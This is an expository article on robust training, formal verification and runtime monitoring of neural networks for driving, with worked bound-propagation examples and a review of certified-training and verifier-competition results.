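# Robust training, formal verification and runtime monitoring of neural networks for driving

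## What robust training, verification and monitoring each do

Robust training, formal verification and runtime monitoring are safeguards against the mistakes of neural networks. Researchers have applied all three to networks that drive cars or help to drive them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets from examples. Engineers do not write the rule by which such a network tells a stop sign from a speed limit sign, so they cannot check the rule by reading the code and need other reasons to trust the network.

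Robust training means any training method meant to keep the network's output correct when something disturbs its input. Formal verification computes a guarantee about the finished network that holds for every input in a stated set. A runtime monitor runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when an input, an internal state or an output looks unsafe or unfamiliar. The three support different claims, which are easy to confuse. Robust training does not always produce a proof, and a verified network may still receive inputs on the road that its proof does not cover.

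### Where the networks sit and how they fail

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an automated car as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Their running example is automatic emergency braking. The sensing stage builds a model of the surroundings, including the positions, outlines and motion of nearby cars and cyclists. A decision stage assesses the situation, and the system overrides the driver and brakes if necessary. They found that neural networks were then used mainly for sensing, while conventional control software usually did the planning. They noted one exception, an experimental Nvidia car with end-to-end control. An end-to-end steering network takes a camera image and returns a steering command without first listing the objects around the car.

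Networks have since taken on later steps in the loop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomous vehicles increasingly incorporate foundation models, very large networks trained on broad data. Some of these take images and text and return actions, so a network can plan the whole route.

Verification needs a precise property to prove, but defining a mistake precisely gets harder as a network's role extends from perception towards planning. A sign classifier makes a mistake when it gives the wrong label. A steering network outputs a number, so someone has to choose how much error to tolerate. For a planner, there may be many acceptable routes through a junction and no single right answer to compare with.

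The failures are of two kinds, and one is sensitivity to small changes. An attacker can search for an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person doesn't notice but the network's answer changes. Rueß and Burton mention attacks that alter a single pixel. Small disturbances can also occur without an attacker, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise among the reasons to care about them.

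The other failure occurs in unfamiliar scenes, or out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish changes of form (weather, light, a different sensor) from changes of content, such as a kind of object absent from training. A proof about small changes does not help on a road that resembles nothing in the training set, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes may miss an adversarial image that looks ordinary.

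### Perturbation sets

Any claim of robustness needs a perturbation set, the set of disturbed inputs over which someone makes the claim. The commonest choice lets every pixel move independently by at most ε. Around an image x₀ with pixel values x₀,ᵢ it is

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses ε = 2/255 on one benchmark of small colour photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, each value may move by up to two levels. The change is tiny, but it may differ from pixel to pixel, and a small photograph has thousands of pixel values.

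Other sets have far fewer degrees of freedom. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) treats brightness as a single number added to every pixel, and translation as two numbers, the vertical and horizontal shifts. Neither kind of set contains the other. A brightness change of 0.1 moves every pixel by about 25 steps, far outside the set with ε = 2/255, but the scene remains easy to recognise. The small-ε set also contains speckled images that no change of brightness could produce. A network may therefore be provably robust to one and fail on the other. Dense fog and low sun lie outside both, and describing either as a set of images is itself a research problem.

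### What training achieves

Kaulen and colleagues write the aim of robust training as a minimum over a maximum. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y),

where f_θ is the network, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximum is the worst that any disturbance in the set can do, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Adversarial training puts a search in its place. An algorithm moves the image step by step in the direction that raises the loss, stays within the set, and trains the network on what it finds.

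The search may miss the worst case, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Kaulen and colleagues accept that the resulting networks resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but stronger attacks may still break them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* that adversarial training works on the types of adversarial example used in training but guarantees nothing about others. Training on images degraded with fog or noise has the same limitation.

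Certified training uses a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for adversarial inputs. This makes robustness easier to prove later, but someone still has to prove it for the finished network. Evidence that robust training worked comes from tests or a verifier.

### What verification proves

For a classifier, the usual property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a test image x₀ with correct label y₀ if it returns y₀ for every image in B(x₀, ε). Since a classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, proving this means showing that the score for y₀ exceeds every other class's score throughout B(x₀, ε). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

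Some papers define the property as an unchanged answer rather than a correct one. Under that definition, if the network's original answer is wrong, a verifier can validly prove that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the set.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns true, and *complete* if it returns true whenever the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to prove a property that holds, in which case it returns unknown. For safety, soundness is the essential requirement. As Szász and colleagues observe, a simple search for adversarial examples that returns true whenever it finds none would be complete, because it cannot find an example when none exists. However, a result of true from this search would not prove that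 the property holds.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) sets a more demanding standard, on which a complete verifier must return either a valid proof or a genuine counterexample, for any network, in finite time. That time can be very long because exact verification is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst case. Kaulen and colleagues report that hard properties often cannot be resolved within a reasonable computing budget. Researchers are therefore interested in sound methods that need little computation but sometimes fail to reach an answer.

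Verification that is sound in theory can also fail in software. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs can make a verifier report a property as verified without a valid proof, and that such errors are hard to catch when no attack finds a counterexample. Most verifiers prove results for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the program in the car rounds at every step. According to Szász and colleagues, the proof therefore does not automatically carry over to that program.

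### Bound propagation on a small network

Bound propagation is the standard low-compute method. It passes a range of inputs through the layers and computes a range that must contain the output. A network with two inputs can show how this works and why it sometimes fails.

The network has two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₂ − h₁

ReLU, the commonest nonlinear step in such networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Read y as the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival, so that the answer is right as long as y is above 0. The input is (0.6, 0.2), which gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.8 and y = 0.4. Now let each input move by up to ε = 0.12. Interval arithmetic takes the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

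| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32 |
| h₁ | 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16 | 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64 |
| h₂ | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 | 0.72 + 0.32 = 1.04 |
| y | 0.56 − 0.64 = −0.08 | 1.04 − 0.16 = 0.88 |

Both hidden ranges are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The final range, [−0.08, 0.88], includes values below zero, so the verifier must return "unknown".

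Yet no input in the set produces −0.08. That output requires both the smallest value of h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.48, and the largest value of h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.72. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x₁. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) identifies ignoring such dependencies as the method's general weakness, and notes that the excess grows as the loose ranges pass through further layers.

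A better method carries the formula along with the range. Since both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged over this set,

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

and with x₂ in [0.08, 0.32] the output lies in [0.16, 0.64]. All of that is above zero, which proves the property. Nothing about the network has changed between the two calculations. The first failed because of the method, and anyone who took "unknown" for "unsafe" would have rejected a network that was fine.

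Another way to reach the same proof is to split the range of x₁ at 0.60 and run plain intervals on each half. For x₁ in [0.48, 0.60], h₁ lies in [0.16, 0.52] and h₂ in [0.56, 0.92], so y is at least 0.04. For x₁ in [0.60, 0.72], h₁ lies in [0.28, 0.64] and h₂ in [0.68, 1.04], and y is again at least 0.04, so both halves pass. Many complete verifiers use this approach, called branch and bound. They divide the problem until a fast method such as plain intervals succeeds on every piece or they find a real counterexample. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that this works because the overestimate shrinks as the input range narrows. The drawback is the number of pieces, since an image has thousands of values to split.

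If ε rises to 0.25, the property is false, because the set then includes the input (0.6, −0.05), which gives h₁ = 0.65, h₂ = 0.55 and y = −0.10. A complete verifier would return this point as a counterexample.

The simple formula also no longer holds for the larger set, because x₁ − x₂ can now range from −0.10 to 0.90 and ReLU bends at zero. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If a ReLU's input range is wholly positive, the output equals the input, and if it is wholly negative, the output is zero; both results are exact. If the range [l, u] crosses zero, the verifier encloses the curve between straight lines, and the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). Here that line is 0.9z + 0.09, where z is the input to the ReLU. At z = 0 it allows an output of 0.09, although the true value is 0. This slack is small, but each unit whose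 range crosses zero adds some. The line does preserve part of the dependence on the inputs, and *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) credits this with tighter results than using only an interval at that unit.

### What a monitor checks

Training and verification finish before the car leaves the factory, whereas a monitor checks inputs as they arrive during driving. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. Some compare operating conditions with the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. Others compare the incoming image with the training data, for instance by its brightness or saturation. A third group checks the network's internal activity or output for signs of an error.

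Only the first of these comparisons uses rules that someone can write down and certify. The others use a standard of what is normal that is learned from data, which brings the usual problems of machine learning. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so even a monitor that detected unfamiliar images perfectly would raise some false alarms and miss some errors.

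A monitor's alarm helps only if another component can react safely in the time left, by handing control to the driver or to a simpler controller.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The safeguards meet in one quantity, the probability that the network errs and no alarm sounds. Let E be an error, A an alarm, and V the set of inputs on which a verifier has proved the property that rules the error out. Since E cannot happen inside V,

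P(E and no A) = P(E, no A, outside V).

The equation holds only if E is a violation of the proved property. For example, a proof that a sign's label stays correct does not rule out errors in locating the sign.

Some invented counts show how the parts interact. Suppose a car processes 10,000 camera frames:

| Invented counts | Inside V | Outside V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, alarm | 0 | 150 | 150 |
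| Error, no alarm | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct, false alarm | 120 | 370 | 490 |
| Correct, no alarm | 5,880 | 3,430 | 9,310 |
| All frames | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 150 of 200 errors, so the probability of an undetected error is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The false alarm rate, the share of acceptable inputs that set off an alarm, is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Even at that rate, fewer than one alarm in four is genuine (150 of 640), and at 30 frames a second the 490 false alarms would all occur within six minutes.

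Verification lets an engineer rule out errors on some frames in advance, but it does not reduce the 50 undetected errors. Only a change to the network or the monitor can do that. In real driving, nobody knows which frames are errors, so any of the 9,360 frames that raised no alarm might be one. The proof narrows these to the 3,480 outside V. This is a real gain, but the guarantee is still very weak, because it only limits undetected errors to 34.8% of frames, while the true figure is 0.5%.

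The proof can also reduce false alarms. If the system could tell that a frame lies in V, it could ignore any alarm on that frame, and the false alarm rate would fall from 5% to 3.8% without adding risk from this type of error.

Measured figures can be much worse than these invented ones. Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on aircraft landing rather than driving, with a network that finds the runway in 2,212 synthetic images. The network erred on 20.2% of them. With all three kinds of monitor in place, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of all images. The monitors also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, which is a false alarm rate of about 39% among the images the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for safety-critical use.

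A second experiment shows how misleading one half of the score can be on its own. With the mildest of three levels of noise added to the images, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs missed no errors because it rejected 99.8% of the images.

### Why a proof about test images does not cover the next frame

In the invented table, 6,000 of the frames lay inside V, far more than the usual kind of proof would cover. A verifier that works through a test set proves the property on a small region around each labelled image, and V is the union of those regions. Two photographs of the same junction, taken a second apart from a moving car, typically differ by more than two steps in many pixels, so a new camera frame will almost never fall inside V.

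*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) already noted a drawback of local robustness, which is that the property need not carry over to unchecked points. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover such a high-dimensional space. A certified accuracy of 60% therefore implies only that about 60% of new frames would pass the same check if someone ran it on them, provided the test images are a fair sample of what the car will meet. The figure does not identify which frames would pass, and the test images are not a fair sample of an unfamiliar road.

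One response is to prove a property of all inputs at once. No useful classifier can keep every answer unchanged under disturbance, because some inputs lie right beside the borders between classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore consider only inputs on which the top score leads the next one by at least some margin δ, and compute the smallest δ for which no disturbance changes the answer. A monitor could then check each frame's margin with almost no extra computation. However, they allowed their method three hours per problem, on small networks that classify digits, clothing and tiny photographs.

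Another response is to run the local check on each input as it arrives, which turns the verifier into a monitor. Liu and colleagues tried this on small image benchmarks. They measured how much an input can be altered before the network's answer might change, and rejected inputs for which this amount was small. On one digit classifier, the rule removed 75% of the ordinary misclassified images with a false alarm rate of 3%. On a less accurate network for small photographs, the measure hardly separated correctly classified inputs from those altered by one simple type of attack. An exact check took 11 seconds per query on a network of about 100 neurons, and an approximate one took under a second. A camera at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame. Hardware faster than the 2020 desktop computer they used would shorten the checks, but driving networks are also far larger.

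In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) remove most of the computation at run time by preparing for the check during training. They compute in advance a limit on how fast each class score can change as the input changes. If, under these limits, no input change within distance ε could erase the top score's lead, the network answers. Otherwise it abstains. On handwritten digits, it gave correct answers that were proved robust for 63% of test images, at a rather large ε.

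A local robustness check on a live camera frame guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. A network can be both stable and wrong on an out-of-distribution input, and because a live frame comes without a label, no local check can distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable right one. Liu and colleagues rely on the observation that wrong answers tend to be less stable, which is useful evidence but has exceptions.

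Engineers therefore need more than proof to connect the verified regions to real driving. They set out the reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They have to justify the choice of perturbation set, the claim that the test images resemble the ODD, and the response to an alarm. They also have to relate errors to accidents, because missing a sign in one frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, while a correct label that comes too late can be fatal. Zheng and colleagues argue that a proved property of a network has practical value only once someone has tied it to what the whole vehicle must do.

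## Training image classifiers so that their robustness can be proved

A neural network can resist every attack tried on it and still be far too hard to verify. Certified training shapes the network so that a verifier can later prove its robustness with a tolerable amount of computation. The most careful measurements of how well this works come from a large comparison of training methods, published in 2026 by researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The study combines robust training with formal verification but has no runtime monitor, and its networks classify small photographs, a very different task from interpreting road scenes.

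Most of the results concern two public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. TinyImageNet holds 110,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Each has a test set of 10,000 photographs. The standard network, CNN-7, has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two more layers that turn the result into class scores.

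### Bounding the worst case from both sides

The worst-case loss that robust training tries to minimise lies between two numbers that a computer can work out:

L_adv ≤ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ≤ L_ver.

The lower number is the adversarial loss, which comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual search for adversarial inputs. PGD starts at the image or at a random point near it and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to that limit. After a few rounds, training uses the loss at the point reached. That point is in the perturbation set, so its loss can't exceed the maximum over the set, but it may be lower.

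The two-input network from the previous section shows the shortfall. Near the input (0.6, 0.2) its output is y = 2x₂, and the answer is right as long as y stays above 0. The loss is log(1 + e^(−y)), which is 0.513 for the undisturbed input, and each input can move by up to 0.12. If PGD stops after two steps of 0.05, it lowers x₂ from 0.20 to 0.10 and reaches a loss of 0.598. The true worst case is at x₂ = 0.08, where the loss is 0.616. One more step would have found it here, but in a deep network the loss has many peaks, and extra steps may lead to one that isn't the highest.

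The upper number is the verified loss. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival, and the training program calculates the loss from these lower bounds. For the small network, interval arithmetic gave y a lower bound of −0.08, so the verified loss is 0.734. Because the bounds are calculated with ordinary arithmetic, the program can work out how the verified loss would change with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce it. In effect, training searches for a network on which this crude calculation is nearly exact.

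Training with tighter bounds does not produce better networks, even though those bounds lie closer to the truth. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best current methods all rely on plain intervals, which are among the loosest bounds available. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation from earlier work that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. They also cite evidence that interval training produces networks on which the intervals themselves become tight.

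### From interval training to mixed losses

Interval training dates from 2019. The network first spends a few epochs (passes through the training set) on the ordinary loss. A ramp-up period follows, during which ε grows from 0 to its final value. In the schedule now in use, the growth is exponential for the first quarter of the period and linear after that. Meanwhile a weight κ moves the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the verified one:

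κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver.

In the original recipe, κ falls from 1 to 0. Both κ and ε change gradually because the intervals in an untrained network widen at every layer. If training started at full ε, the verified loss would be very large and of little use as a guide.

Interval training has a cost in accuracy, because it penalises the network for outputs that no input in the set can produce. SABR, a method from 2023, reduces that penalty by propagating a smaller box. It runs PGD to find a damaging point, places a box of radius τε around that point (shifting it if necessary so that it stays within the original set), and computes the interval loss over the small box only. MTL-IBP, published in 2024, keeps the full box and mixes the two estimates:

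α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

On the small network, with the two-step attack, the methods give these values:

| Estimate of the worst-case loss | Lowest y assumed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| PGD, two steps | 0.20 | 0.598 |
| SABR, τ = 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.609 |
| *True worst case* | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | (a mixture) | 0.666 |
| SABR, τ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.673 |
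| Intervals over the whole set | −0.08 | 0.734 |

The SABR loss can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss, depending on τ and on how good the attack was. The MTL-IBP loss can also be too high or too low. A low training loss under either method therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, even on the training images. This does no harm as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network, because the loss only has to guide the weights.

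The best settings depend strongly on ε. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found good MTL-IBP networks with α between 0.001 and 0.002, which puts almost all the weight on the adversarial loss. At 8/255, the good values of α ran from about 0.2 to 0.5. For SABR, the good values of τ were between 0.01 and 0.03 at 2/255 and between 0.3 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even an α of 0.001 can influence training, because loose bounds make the verified loss far larger than the adversarial loss.

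Melis and colleagues used a similar mixed loss on TinyImageNet and lowered the weight on the bound through eight values, from 0.05 to 0.0005. Accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack both rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped steeply. The networks beyond that point would have looked like the best of the series if they had been judged only on standard accuracy and attack tests.

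### What the networks achieve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures for networks of this kind. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on each network for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" networks have more filters in each layer. Standard accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that the network classifies correctly.

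| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

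In the first row, the network classified 8,354 of the 10,000 photographs correctly, and the verifier proved 6,604 of those answers stable. The verifier ran out of time on 658 photographs. If those are the only undecided cases, changing each value by at most two brightness levels can overturn about 1,100 correct answers.

These are strong results for a guarantee that covers every image in the set. But once ε reaches 8/255, a change of about 3% of the brightness range, the networks are poor classifiers by everyday standards, mislabeling more than four in ten ordinary photographs with only ten classes to choose from.

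Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts timed out, and those attempts alone used more than 830 hours of running time. The timeouts also make the networks harder to compare. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is 60.28%, against 66.04% for the standard one. But the timed-out cases could be robust or not, so the wide network's true figure could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may well be more robust but harder to verify. Because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, a better verifier could reverse the order without any change to the weights.

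### How much of the progress was tuning

Each training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers had reported one or two hand-picked combinations. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing these does little to show which method is better. They instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of results where raising one accuracy would lower the other.

To find the fronts, they gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark. An optimisation program chose the settings for each run based on earlier results. They scored the networks during the search with a fast, incomplete verifier, and ran α,β-CROWN only on selected networks from the resulting front.

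The retuned methods often did much better than their published versions. These examples set the results from an earlier benchmark study beside comparable networks from the new search:

| Method, images and ε | Earlier: standard / certified | Retuned: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
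| Interval training, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, is a variant of interval training that uses tighter bounds early in training. Part of the gain from both methods came from restoring the gradual shift of κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Readers of the earlier papers would have credited the newer methods with an advantage that came partly from how they were tuned.

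At 2/255 the newer methods do keep a real lead. SABR gives the best standard accuracies, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. Along the SABR front, each point of standard accuracy given up brings a smaller gain in certified accuracy. Going from 83.10% to 81.96% standard accuracy raised certified accuracy by about four points, from 60.03% to 64.11%, but going down another two points raised it by only 0.4 points.

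At 8/255, all the methods reach only about 35% certified accuracy, including the one from 2019, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled. That conclusion holds for interval-based training of ordinary ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues list a published result of 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy for SortNet, whose architecture guarantees that its outputs never change by more than its inputs do. This result isn't conclusive, because SortNet is well behind the other methods at 2/255, with 56.94% certified accuracy, but it suggests that the limit at 8/255 comes from the approach rather than the task.

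Published certified accuracies, including the retuned ones above, are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which are supposed to stand in for images nobody has seen. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255 every front from the repeat was worse than its counterpart, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Some of the drop may have occurred because the images set aside were not available for training.

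Random variation also matters. Training with the same settings from three random starting points gave standard deviations of up to half a percentage point, and Kaulen and colleagues ignore differences smaller than that. Many claimed advances fall below this threshold. For example, Melis and colleagues report that their new method beats the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by an average of 0.37 points of certified accuracy.

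Few groups have the computing power to check such claims. Complete verification of the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 227 hours and hardly changed the front. Kaulen and colleagues would like the field to aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than keep raising time limits to verify the last few images.

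### What the guarantee costs

Adversarial training is the obvious alternative, because it usually gives better accuracy and requires no proof. The work of Melis and colleagues allows a direct comparison on CNN-7. They first train a network, the teacher, on PGD attacks. They then train a second network of the same design, the student, with a loss that combines two terms. The first term penalizes differences between the student's class probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the clean image. The second is the interval loss.

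This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to copy the teacher on clean images only, with no interval loss, its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

The table gives their main results. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and a classifier's accuracy under it is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

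| Images and ε | Network | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

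The "about 0" figure comes from an attempt by Melis and colleagues to verify the first ten test images for each teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each. They verified none. Ten images are too few to establish a rate near zero, but the result indicates that verifying a teacher on the whole test set would be infeasible with current tools.

The main benefit of certified training is knowing more precisely how robust a network is. At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's is known only to be at most 41.99%. The teacher is probably more robust, if AutoAttack is close to the worst case. A stronger attack could greatly reduce the teacher's figure, but it could reduce the student's by no more than 0.85 points.

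Whether that is worth losing twenty points of standard accuracy depends on the use. A car encounters ordinary scenes all the time and deliberate pixel attacks rarely, if ever, so at 8/255 even a firm proof would not justify many more mistakes on ordinary scenes. At 2/255 the loss is 9.5 points, which is still a lot. The real gap in standard accuracy is likely to be wider than the table shows, because the table compares only seven-layer networks. Adversarial training needs no bounds, so engineers can apply it to much larger ones.

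### How researchers compare verifiers

Certified training can show only as much robustness as the verifier can prove, so the verifier's speed and reliability matter as much as the training. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. A task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers group related tasks into benchmarks and run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours.

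According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and nothing for a timeout, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks, and an extended track had six more benchmarks.

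α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 and solved 3,164 of the tasks. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the result. If that isn't enough, it applies branch and bound. For images it usually leaves the pixel ranges whole and splits undecided ReLU units into their positive and negative cases. The trouble is that k undecided units can produce up to 2^k combinations. Networks with tight bounds need few such splits, which is why certified training makes verification so much cheaper.

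Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that runs a PGD attack, tries two kinds of linear bound without splitting, and stops if these fail. It solved 1,551 tasks, or 46%, but only 544 of these were proofs, compared with 1,982 proofs by α,β-CROWN.

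Verifiers still give wrong answers. The organisers counted one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, a newcomer with a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, but only false proofs would give a car maker unjustified confidence.

For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool that claims a violation must supply an input that breaks the property when the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they stopped allowing inputs slightly outside the permitted set. If the output breaks the property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool that reported a proof. Some benchmarks have built-in answers to catch false proofs, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output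 a proof that a separate program can check.

One of the new benchmarks used Kaulen's six networks and had 60 tasks. He grouped the test images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them and drew from each group, so the 60 tasks included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds. The average time limit for these tasks in the competition was six minutes.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach avoids bounds on the network's layers altogether. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the commonest answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the image whose total size is less than

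r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Total size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is 0.58.

The formula's main advantage is that it holds for networks of any size, but it applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. The program also has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. Claiming p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all get the same label. For a camera at 30 frames a second, that means more than 20,000 runs of the network every second.

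A guarantee about total size also gives less protection against small changes to every pixel as images grow. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255 produces a total change of 0.43, which is inside the radius of 0.58. In a full-HD video frame, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours, the same change per value produces a total change of 19.6. To cover that with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 8.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would make any picture unrecognisable.

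### From small photographs to a camera frame

A full-HD frame has about 6.2 million values, roughly 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph and 500 times as many as a TinyImageNet one. Larger images generally need deeper networks, and the error of interval bounds grows with depth. Results on TinyImageNet hint at the difficulty. The dataset has many more classes than CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels per photograph, and the best of Kaulen's networks reached 28.35% certified accuracy on it, even with ε halved to 1/255.

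Some VNN-COMP benchmarks have larger inputs. One uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values, but some of the properties to be verified allow only one pixel to change. An aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million inputs but only six tasks. The competition's object detector, a reduced version of the YOLO network, takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

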